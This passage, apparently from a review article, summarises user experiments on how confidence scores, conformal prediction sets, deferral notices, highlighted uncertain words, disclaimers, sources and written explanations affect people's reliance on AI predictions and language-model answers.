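*Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration* tested whether people follow an AI more when its confidence is higher. The 2020 study had 72 online workers predict whether people in the 1994 United States census earned more than $50,000 a year. After each prediction, they chose between their own answer and a machine-learning model's. Half of them saw the model's confidence, stated as how many times out of ten it was right about similar people.

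The researchers drew equal numbers of cases from five levels of model confidence between 50% and 100%. Participants who saw confidence scores chose the model's answer more often when its confidence was above 80%, while those who saw no scores chose it about equally often at every level. The scores had this effect even on participants who had to decide whether to use the model's answer without seeing it.

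The confidence scores improved trust calibration but did not significantly improve accuracy. Participants working alone were right on 65% of these cases, and the model was right on 75%. Participants rarely disagreed with the model when its confidence score was high, so following it more often changed few answers. When the score was low, participants were also likely to be wrong, and on average they were less accurate than the model at every confidence level. Using their own answers instead of the model's on low-confidence cases would therefore have lowered their accuracy.

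The overlap in errors may come partly from the study's design. To help participants, the researchers showed them what share of people with each attribute, such as a given occupation, had a high income. They calculated these shares from the model's training data, so participants had little information that wasn't also available to the model. Some participants knew the person's marital status when their version of the model didn't use it, but this made no significant difference to how often they chose the model's answer.

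In a second experiment, nine new participants saw an explanation of how much each attribute contributed to the prediction. Like participants given no extra information, they chose the model's answer about equally often at every confidence level. To recognise an uncertain prediction, they would have had to notice that the contributions for and against a high income nearly cancelled out. The researchers suspect that participants instead checked whether the main reason was sensible. Being married, for example, was a plausible reason to predict a high income whether or not the model was confident. But with only nine people in each group, the experiment could have missed a modest effect.

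An atypicality flag would have the same problem, except where people know something that isn't in the training data, as with the three-bathroom apartment.

### Correcting the displayed probability

People may not respond much to a more accurate confidence score. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) studied decisions based on predictions from small neural networks. In one experiment, 150 people saw the probability of rain and rated how likely they were to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people rated how likely they were to approve a loan, then saw the probability of repayment and could change their rating. Participants learned the outcome after each case.

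Calibration reduced the networks' average error from 8.9% to 0.8% for rain and from 6.4% to 0.6% for loans. Yuksekgonul and colleagues achieved a correction of about the same size for ResNet152 on atypical images. Yet the correlation between the displayed probabilities and participants' decisions hardly changed.

The researchers then adjusted the calibrated probabilities for the way people perceive them. According to prospect theory, a theory of how people make decisions under risk, a displayed probability p feels like:

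w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

Nizri and colleagues used γ = 0.71, at which a probability of 90% feels like about 79% and one of 10% feels like about 17%. To offset this, their formula converts a calibrated probability of 80% to about 94% for display. In both experiments, the adjusted probabilities correlated more strongly with participants' decisions than the calibrated ones did. Stated trust did not differ significantly between the unadjusted, calibrated and adjusted versions.

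A higher correlation shows that people's ratings followed the displayed numbers more closely, not that their decisions were better. Here, the displayed numbers no longer matched how often it rained or how often borrowers repaid. Correlation can also miss a useful response to calibration. If a better forecast led everyone to rate themselves one point less likely to cancel, the correlation would stay the same. So calibration may have changed decisions in ways the researchers did not measure.

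### How a prediction set works

Instead of a single answer with a probability, a system can show a list of possible answers, known as a prediction set. Conformal prediction is a method for choosing the length of each list so that, on average, the lists contain the correct answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In the basic form of the method, each labelled case in a calibration set gets a score:

score = 1 − probability that the model gave to the correct label

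Suppose there are 99 calibration images. The method sorts their scores from lowest to highest and takes the one in position (99 + 1) × 90%, the 90th, as its threshold. If that score is 0.85, the set for a new image includes every label with a probability of at least 15%:

| New image | Model's probabilities | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|
| Clear photograph of a wolf | wolf 92%, dog 6%, fox 2% | wolf |
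| Blurred photograph of a dog | wolf 45%, dog 35%, fox 20% | wolf, dog, fox |
| Dog in an unusual costume | wolf 96%, dog 3%, fox 1% | wolf |

The long prediction set for the blurred photograph signals that the model has low confidence. The dog in the costume is also unusual, but the model gives a wrong answer with high confidence, so the set is short and leaves out the correct answer. Like a confidence score, a prediction set gives no warning in such a case.

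### When the coverage guarantee fails

Coverage is the share of prediction sets that contain the correct answer. Conformal prediction guarantees the chosen coverage only if new cases come from the same mix as the calibration cases. Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) note in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift* that coverage can fall below the chosen level when that mix changes. Their method reduces this loss but produces larger sets.

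Even when the guarantee holds, it holds only on average across all cases. For example, if prediction sets contain the correct answer for 93% of 900 typical inputs and 63% of 100 atypical ones, they contain it in 837 + 63 = 900 of 1,000 cases. That is the guaranteed 90%, but the sets miss the correct answer in 37% of the atypical cases.

Yuksekgonul and colleagues found this pattern with ResNet50 on ImageNet. Two common conformal methods reached the 95% coverage target overall but fell short on highly atypical inputs. Setting separate thresholds for groups of images with similar confidence and atypicality improved coverage on those inputs. The average prediction set shrank from 21.3 to 15.6 labels with one method and grew from 4.2 to 9.1 with the other.

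*Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (2026) reports a similar failure on a mixture of 90% ordinary and 10% corrupted images. Standard prediction sets reached 90% coverage overall but had lower coverage on images whose nearest neighbours the model had often misclassified. A user who saw only the 90% figure would trust the sets too much for these images.

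### Labelling distorted photographs

Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, tested prediction sets on out-of-distribution inputs. They asked 600 people to each label 16 ImageNet photographs, choosing from 1,000 labels. Twelve of these photographs had heavy blur, snow or frost added. The predictions came from a Wide ResNet, an image classifier that was right on 82.5% of undistorted photographs.

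The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no prediction, the classifier's top answer with its probability, its top ten answers with their probabilities, or a conformal prediction set without probabilities. An image counted as hard if the classifier gave the correct label a probability below about 50%. The table shows participants' estimated accuracy on hard out-of-distribution images.

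| Average set size | No prediction | Top answer | Top ten | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 labels | 23.6% | 16.9% | 36.3% | 45.1% |
| 91 labels | 52.2% | 40.9% | 30.1% | 51.1% |

The classifier's top answer was wrong for all ten images in the first group and for nine of the ten in the second. People who saw that answer did worse than people who saw no prediction, which suggests they relied on it too much. People who saw prediction sets did much better than people who saw no prediction on the first group and about equally well on the second. The researchers suggest that withholding the prediction might be better for images like the second group.

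The long sets may have worked as a warning, or they may just have been better lists. They contained the correct label for 90% of the images in each row, compared with 60% and 20% for the top ten. About half of the participants with sets chose all their answers for out-of-distribution images from the set, so they seem to have used it as a list of options rather than as a reason to ignore the AI.

The prediction sets made participants less accurate on easy out-of-distribution images. Participants who saw the sets were right 79.5% of the time, compared with 89.6% for those who saw only the top answer, which was always correct.

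Users could not have told from set size alone which images were hard. Sets averaged 28 labels for the easy images with larger sets and 30 for the hard images with smaller sets, yet the classifier's top answer was right for all of these easy images and wrong for all of these hard ones. A person who treated 30 labels as a sign of a wrong top answer would have rejected many correct answers.

These results also depend on the kind of distortion. Heavy blur usually made the classifier spread its probability over more labels. For hard images, the median prediction set grew from 15 labels without distortion to 59 with one type of blur. Coverage on distorted images was typically about 80% instead of the intended 95%, but it was at least 90% in each group of images that the researchers chose. Participants might have done worse with distortions that made the classifier assign high probability to wrong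 labels.

### Shorter lists or a signal of doubt

*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tests whether varying the length of the list helps. It compares conformal sets with lists of exactly three labels, matched so that both contain the correct answer about equally often. The main experiment had 450 participants, with 50 in each combination of task and display.

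One task was to identify objects in photographs shown for 0.22 seconds, with help from CLIP. The other two were to identify the emotion in an online comment and the type of thing a name referred to, with help from versions of the language model RoBERTa. People given conformal sets were more accurate than people given lists of three in all three tasks (p = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.0008). In the emotion task, for example, they were right 59.1% of the time, compared with 55.4%.

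The conformal sets were also shorter, averaging 1.7 to 2.5 labels, so participants had fewer wrong answers to choose from. The experiment cannot separate this benefit from the benefit of knowing how uncertain the model was. The sets helped most when they contained a single label. A single label showed people when to follow the model, much like DiSorbo and colleagues' message that a case resembled the training data.

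Long sets are less clearly useful. Participants without help also did worse on cases where the model produced long sets, so the same cases were again hard for both people and models. A long set could still prompt people to take more care. But Cresswell and colleagues warn that the coverage they told participants about may not hold for these cases. They drew their test cases from the same data as the calibration cases and did not test out-of-distribution inputs.

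The final choice matters to a decision-maker, not whether the correct answer was somewhere in the prediction set. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the value of prediction sets is still hard to establish because it is unclear how coverage (how often the sets contain the correct answer) relates to people's goals and strategies.

### Saying that the AI has deferred

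A system can also withhold its prediction and leave the decision to a person, which is called deferral. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied what to tell people when a system defers. Their 198 participants judged whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti contained an animal. An ensemble of AI models had deferred on all 80 photographs because its score fell in a range where people were likely to be more accurate.

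Participants saw 20 photographs with each of four messages. They did not know that the AI had deferred on all of them. The researchers chose the photographs so that the AI's prediction was right for half. The last two figures below are calculated from averages in the paper.

| Message | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|
| No message | 58.4% |
| The AI deferred | 61.9% |
| The AI's prediction | about 56.4% |
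| The AI deferred, with its prediction | about 58.9% |

The deferral notice raised accuracy and the prediction lowered it, whether or not participants saw the other. Bondi and colleagues suggest that the notice made people concentrate harder because they expected a difficult photograph, but the study did not record how long people took, so this could not be checked.

The notice seems to have kept people from being misled by wrong predictions. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw its prediction without the notice were right only 41.9% of the time. With each of the other three messages, including the prediction with the notice, participants were right about half the time, which is no better than guessing.

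Compared with no message, showing a wrong prediction lowered people's accuracy by 8.7 percentage points, and showing a right one raised it by 5.1. Right predictions had less room to help because most of them matched the answers people already had. People also followed the AI more when they were unsure of their own answer.

Deferral may help less in practice than in this experiment, where the AI was right on half of the photographs. Across all the photographs on which it deferred, the AI was right 57.7% of the time. Without seeing its prediction, participants were right on 66.3% of the photographs that the AI classified correctly and 50.5% of the others. On the full set of deferred photographs, they would therefore be right about 60% of the time, only slightly more often than the AI. Bondi and colleagues do not expect their results to hold for every dataset or for people with more expertise.

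The deferral notice resembles an atypicality flag, but the system chose which photographs to defer using only the AI's score. It would not have deferred an unusual photograph with a confident score.

### Comparisons with an atypicality flag

The experiments on apartments and outliers did not compare their warnings with a confidence score. Radensky and colleagues' second study showed confidence scores, but its alerts only drew attention to those scores, so it provides little evidence about a flag based on the input.

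As of December 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared an atypicality flag with a confidence score on the same cases, added such a flag to a prediction set, or tested whether the flag works better when the prediction is hidden.

A fair test would randomly assign people to see a confidence score, a flag for atypical predictions, both or neither. It would need to include atypical cases where the model has high confidence, since the two signals disagree there, and the model would need to be right in some of those cases and wrong in others. Another group could see a confidence score corrected for atypicality. If that group did as well as people who saw both signals, developers could leave out the flag.

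## Highlighted words and inconsistencies in language-model answers

A single flag can cover a classifier's prediction, but a language model's answer may contain a dozen claims, some right and some wrong. Developers have tried highlighting doubtful words, attaching a warning to every answer, and adding explanations or sources that users can check. The user experiments described here tested models released between 2022 and 2024. They provide evidence about how people read such answers, but they don't measure how often current models are wrong.

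### Why an improbable word may be correct

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, given the text so far, and then selects one. A system can highlight low-probability tokens, which in effect flags individual words as atypical.

A low probability often has a harmless cause. Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, give the example of a model naming a new variable in a program. Many names would work equally well, so each gets a low probability. The same happens when there are several correct ways to write the code. Models can also give a high probability to something false.

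In an invented example, a system highlights every word with a probability below 50%:

| Word | Probability | Highlighted? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variable name "total", where "sum" would also work | 30% | yes | yes |
| Wrong year, with several other years almost as probable | 20% | yes | no |
| Wrong year that appears often in the training data | 95% | no | no |

Only the second highlight is useful. The first is a false alarm, and the system does not highlight the wrong year in the last row. Because each word's probability depends on the preceding text, a mistake can also make later errors look normal. For example, once a model has written a wrong answer, the words that support it may be highly probable.

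### Unusual code and code that needs changing

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested whether it is better to highlight improbable tokens or tokens that probably need editing. Their participants were 30 employees of a large American technology company who had experience with Python. They had up to ten minutes for each of three short programming tasks. They started from code that Codex, OpenAI's code-writing model at the time, wrote in June 2022. All three pieces of code contained errors.

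Each participant did one task without highlights, one with the least probable tokens highlighted, and one with the tokens most likely to need editing highlighted. The researchers identified the tokens most likely to need editing by asking six other programmers to correct the same code for each task, then highlighting any token that at least four of them had changed. Both kinds of highlighting covered about the same amount of text, 205 and 203 characters.

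| Average result | No highlights | Least probable tokens | Tokens likeliest to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per task | 9.3 | 9.6 | 8.6 |
| Automatic tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Characters added | 149 | 122 | 92 |
| Usefulness of highlights (1–7) | – | 2.9 | 3.9 |

Programmers finished faster with edit-based highlights than with probability-based ones, which marked improbable tokens (p = 0.003). The speed advantage of edit-based highlights over no highlights was borderline (p = 0.066), and the differences in tests passed could be due to chance (p = 0.145). Probability-based highlights brought no measurable benefit, and one participant said of them that "it was noise, so I completely ignored it".

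The edits explain this result. When programmers saw no highlights, they changed or removed 20.7% of all tokens. The next table gives the figures for the two groups of tokens that the researchers highlighted for only some participants.

| Tokens | Changed when not highlighted | Changed when highlighted |
|---|---|---|
| Least probable | 23.2% | 26.1% |
| Likeliest to need editing | 46.5% | 64.7% |

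Improbable tokens were hardly more likely to need changing than other tokens, so highlighting them gave programmers little reason to change them. In one task, the code added an unwanted "0" to every result. The edit-based highlights marked only that "0", while the probability-based highlights marked correct words such as "if", "else" and "return".

A developer with records of past corrections can flag probable errors directly instead of using unusual tokens as a proxy. But this experiment tested such flags under ideal conditions, because the records came from the same code that participants had to correct. A real system would have to predict edits to new code. It would also miss any mistake that programmers usually overlook, because nobody would have corrected it.

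Highlights cannot mark something that is missing. The code with the extra "0" also failed to handle one special case. Three of the nine programmers who had edit-based highlights for this task submitted the code without fixing the omission, as did three of the ten with probability-based highlights and two of the eleven with no highlights. Several participants said they had taken a lack of highlighting as a sign that the code was correct.

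### Disclaimers, highlights and implicit answers

People might respond differently to highlights in ordinary prose. For *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (2024, presented at the CHI 2025 conference), Bo, Wan and Anderson ran an experiment with 400 online workers. Each participant answered two difficult questions from the LSAT, the American law-school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two glass jars. They gave a first answer, read advice from GPT-4o and answered again. The researchers prepared right and wrong advice for the LSAT questions and showed each equally often.

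They randomly assigned participants to one of four versions of the advice:

- the advice alone
- the advice with a disclaimer that asked the reader to verify it
- the advice with uncertain words highlighted, in pink if a token's probability was below about 61% and in red if it was below about 37%
- an implicit answer, which argued for one of the options without naming it

The next table covers the LSAT questions on which a participant's first answer differed from the advice. Unlike the RSR of Schemmer and colleagues, the over-reliance rate here includes cases where the participant and GPT-4o gave different wrong answers.

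| Version | Over-reliance | Under-reliance |
|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 56% | 34% |
| Disclaimer | 44% (p = 0.05) | 29% (p = 0.2) |
| Highlighting | 38% (p = 0.01) | 48% (p = 0.1) |
| Implicit answer | 37% (p = 0.002) | 42% (p = 0.2) |

With highlighting, participants adopted wrong advice 18 percentage points less often and right advice 14 points less often, so the highlights seem to have made them warier of the advice in general. The drop for right advice could be due to chance, but there is little sign that the highlights helped people tell which advice to doubt. Participants who saw highlights gained more confidence after a wrong decision about whether to follow the advice than after a right one (p = 0.03). They also rated the advice as less accurate and less helpful than participants who saw no highlights did.

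The disclaimer had the best results on these questions, since both error rates were lower with it. Bo and colleagues combined the two rates by dividing the share of right advice people adopted by the share of wrong advice they adopted. This ratio rose from 1.17 to 1.62 with the disclaimer (p = 0.04).

The disclaimer was worded the same way for right and wrong advice, so people could not use it to tell which advice to reject. If it helped, it must have made people check the advice more carefully. The result may also be a fluke, because it was the only significant one among the twelve comparisons of this ratio that the researchers reported. Final accuracy on the LSAT questions did not differ significantly between the groups.

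None of the three changes significantly improved the ratio for the jars. The implicit answer left out the last step of the calculation, and many participants seem to have ignored the advice rather than work out that step themselves. If any movement towards the advice counts as reliance, over-reliance fell from 85% to 57%, but under-reliance rose from 9% to 33%. Highlighting mainly reduced the share of people who adopted good advice in full, from 47% to 30% (p = 0.02).

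Other research suggests that a standing disclaimer is unlikely to help much. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin, 2026) reviewed experiments on hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements by a model, and found that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment, the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not significantly change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. Describing where a system tends to fail looked more promising.

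Tailored warnings also did better than standard ones in *Enhancing Critical Thinking with AI* (2025). When answers contained serious hallucinations, participants were right 81% of the time with tailored warnings, 69% with standard warnings and 56% with none. When answers contained no hallucinations, all three groups were right at least 97% of the time. However, a system has to detect an error before it can tailor a warning to it.

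### When highlighting increases agreement

Highlighting can also make people follow a model more. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people without medical jobs eight difficult medical questions, with answers written by GPT-4o mini. Half of the answers were wrong. Participants could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to see no uncertainty information, one score for the whole answer, a score for each step of the reasoning, or a shade of red behind each word. They calculated the word scores from token probabilities:

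uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log-probability of its tokens)

If a word consists of three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 80%, its uncertainty is about 29%.

| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
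| Words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

With highlighted words, overall agreement with the model's answers rose significantly, from 67.4% to 73.0%. Agreement rose by about 6 percentage points for both right and wrong answers, and accuracy did not improve.

With the LSAT questions, by contrast, highlighting made people more reluctant to follow GPT-4o. One difference is that the LSAT participants had already committed to their own answers. People who hadn't already answered may have been reassured by the many unshaded words. Neither experiment tested this explanation.

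The scores may also have been of little use to readers. Villavicencio and colleagues did not select answers based on how good their uncertainty estimates were, and they note that such estimates are often overconfident. They also balanced the questions for correctness and degree of uncertainty. If wrong answers were no more uncertain than right ones, readers could not have used the scores to find the errors.

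Scores for reasoning steps did not raise agreement, but participants who saw them opened links for 31.8% of questions, compared with 55.7% for those who saw no scores, and searched the web less often. The researchers suggest that people used the scores to judge the answer instead of checking it elsewhere. The scores came with a diagram of arguments for and against the answer, so the diagram itself could have had this effect.

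*SpanUQ* (2026), which presents a method for scoring each claim in an answer, warns that readers may assume that text without highlights has been checked. This assumption would be most dangerous with methods that ask a model the same question several times and look for disagreement, because they give a very low uncertainty score to a false claim that the model repeats every time.

### Contradictions, explanations and sources

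A contradiction is stronger evidence of a mistake than an improbable word. If two statements cannot both be true, at least one is false, whatever probability the model gave them. Readers can sometimes find contradictions without special software.

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, studied how people react to language-model answers. In August 2024, 308 online workers each answered eight factual questions with help from a fictional AI system called Theta. The researchers had written Theta's answers using ChatGPT and the search engine Perplexity, both running GPT-4o. Each question had two possible answers, and fewer than half of the people in a pilot study had answered it correctly. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Each of its answers came with an explanation, links to three sources, both or neither.

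| Theta's answer came with | Agreed when right | Agreed when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing else | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations increased agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources increased agreement with right answers and reduced it with wrong ones, as a good flag should. The sources gave participants evidence from outside the model, and the researchers found them generally accurate. But 189 of the 308 participants never opened one. When Theta was wrong, participants who opened a source were right 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for those who had sources but did not open them.

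Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One stated that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, a share of roughly half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers with inconsistent explanations and 83.3% of those with consistent ones (p = 0.002).

The contradictions thus seem to have removed most of the persuasive effect of an explanation, without making people reject the answer. Participants agreed with about 73% of the wrong answers that had no explanation and with slightly fewer of those that contradicted themselves. Many may not have noticed the contradiction, since spotting the one about Brazil takes some arithmetic.

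Kim and colleagues did not insert the contradictions themselves, so the three questions may have differed from the rest in other ways that made people doubt the answers. None of the explanations for right answers contained a contradiction, so the experiment can't show whether one would lead people to reject a right answer. The researchers suggest highlighting inconsistencies for users but did not test this.

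### When a written explanation hides a bad prediction

A poor explanation could serve as a warning if readers recognise that it is poor. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Fool Me Once?* with 85 doctors and medical students, most of them not specialists in radiology. Each participant looked at 80 chest x-rays and judged whether the finding an AI suggested for each one was present. They saw 20 x-rays with each of four displays: the suggestion alone, with a heatmap, with a written explanation, or with both. The AI combined a DenseNet image classifier with a network that wrote text, and its suggestions were correct for about 70% of the x-rays. Three expert radiologists had rated how much of each explanation was medically correct.

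Across all the x-rays, accuracy did not differ significantly between the displays. When the AI was wrong, however, participants with only written explanations were 6.2 percentage points less accurate than those with heatmaps and 7.3 points less accurate than those with both. Written explanations were most misleading when they were largely correct but the AI's suggestion was wrong. In those cases, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than they were without an explanation.

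Written explanations also made participants less sensitive to bad reasons. When the AI's suggestion was right but the explanation was poor, they were 6.6 points more accurate with text than with heatmaps, because they followed the suggestion anyway. A poor heatmap was more likely to make them reject the suggestion, which improved their accuracy when the AI was wrong but reduced it when the AI was right.

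Showing text and heatmap explanations together worked best when good explanations accompanied right suggestions and poor explanations accompanied wrong ones. Participants were then 7.1 points more accurate than with text alone. The heatmap may have let them check whether the text described the right part of the image. Even so, participants ranked text alone highest on average and heatmaps lowest. They also believed that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although all four versions were equally accurate.

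An explanation can make even an out-of-distribution input sound normal. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Quality Without Usefulness*, using two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as judges. No people took part, so the results only suggest how human readers might react.

The predictions came from a machine-learning model that forecast a French household's weekly electricity use from its use in earlier weeks. The researchers created out-of-distribution inputs by making earlier use unusually low in cold seasons and unusually high in warm ones. The judges saw the inputs, the forecast, each input's contribution to the forecast and the model's usual accuracy, and decided whether the forecast was reliable. In some cases they also saw an explanation by one of the two language models.

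| Inputs | Called unreliable without explanation | Called unreliable with explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 5.0% | 1.7% |
| Out-of-distribution | 30.0% | 15.0% |

The explanations halved the share of out-of-distribution forecasts that the judges called unreliable. The judges also called fewer ordinary forecasts unreliable, although that difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). In the researchers' statistical model, the explanations cut the odds of an "unreliable" verdict to about a third for both kinds of forecast. They therefore seem to have made the judges more trusting of both kinds, rather than worse at telling them apart.

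Having an explanation may matter more than what it says. In a related task, the judges estimated the size of a forecast's error. Explanations written for a different week raised their confidence about as much as the correct ones, and neither kind made the judges significantly more accurate.

The language models that wrote the explanations were given the unusual inputs but described them as if they made sense. Lukassen and colleagues suggest adding a separate signal, calculated from the training data, that flags unusual inputs. They would place it before the explanation, so that fluent text would be less likely to hide the anomaly, but they did not test this arrangement.
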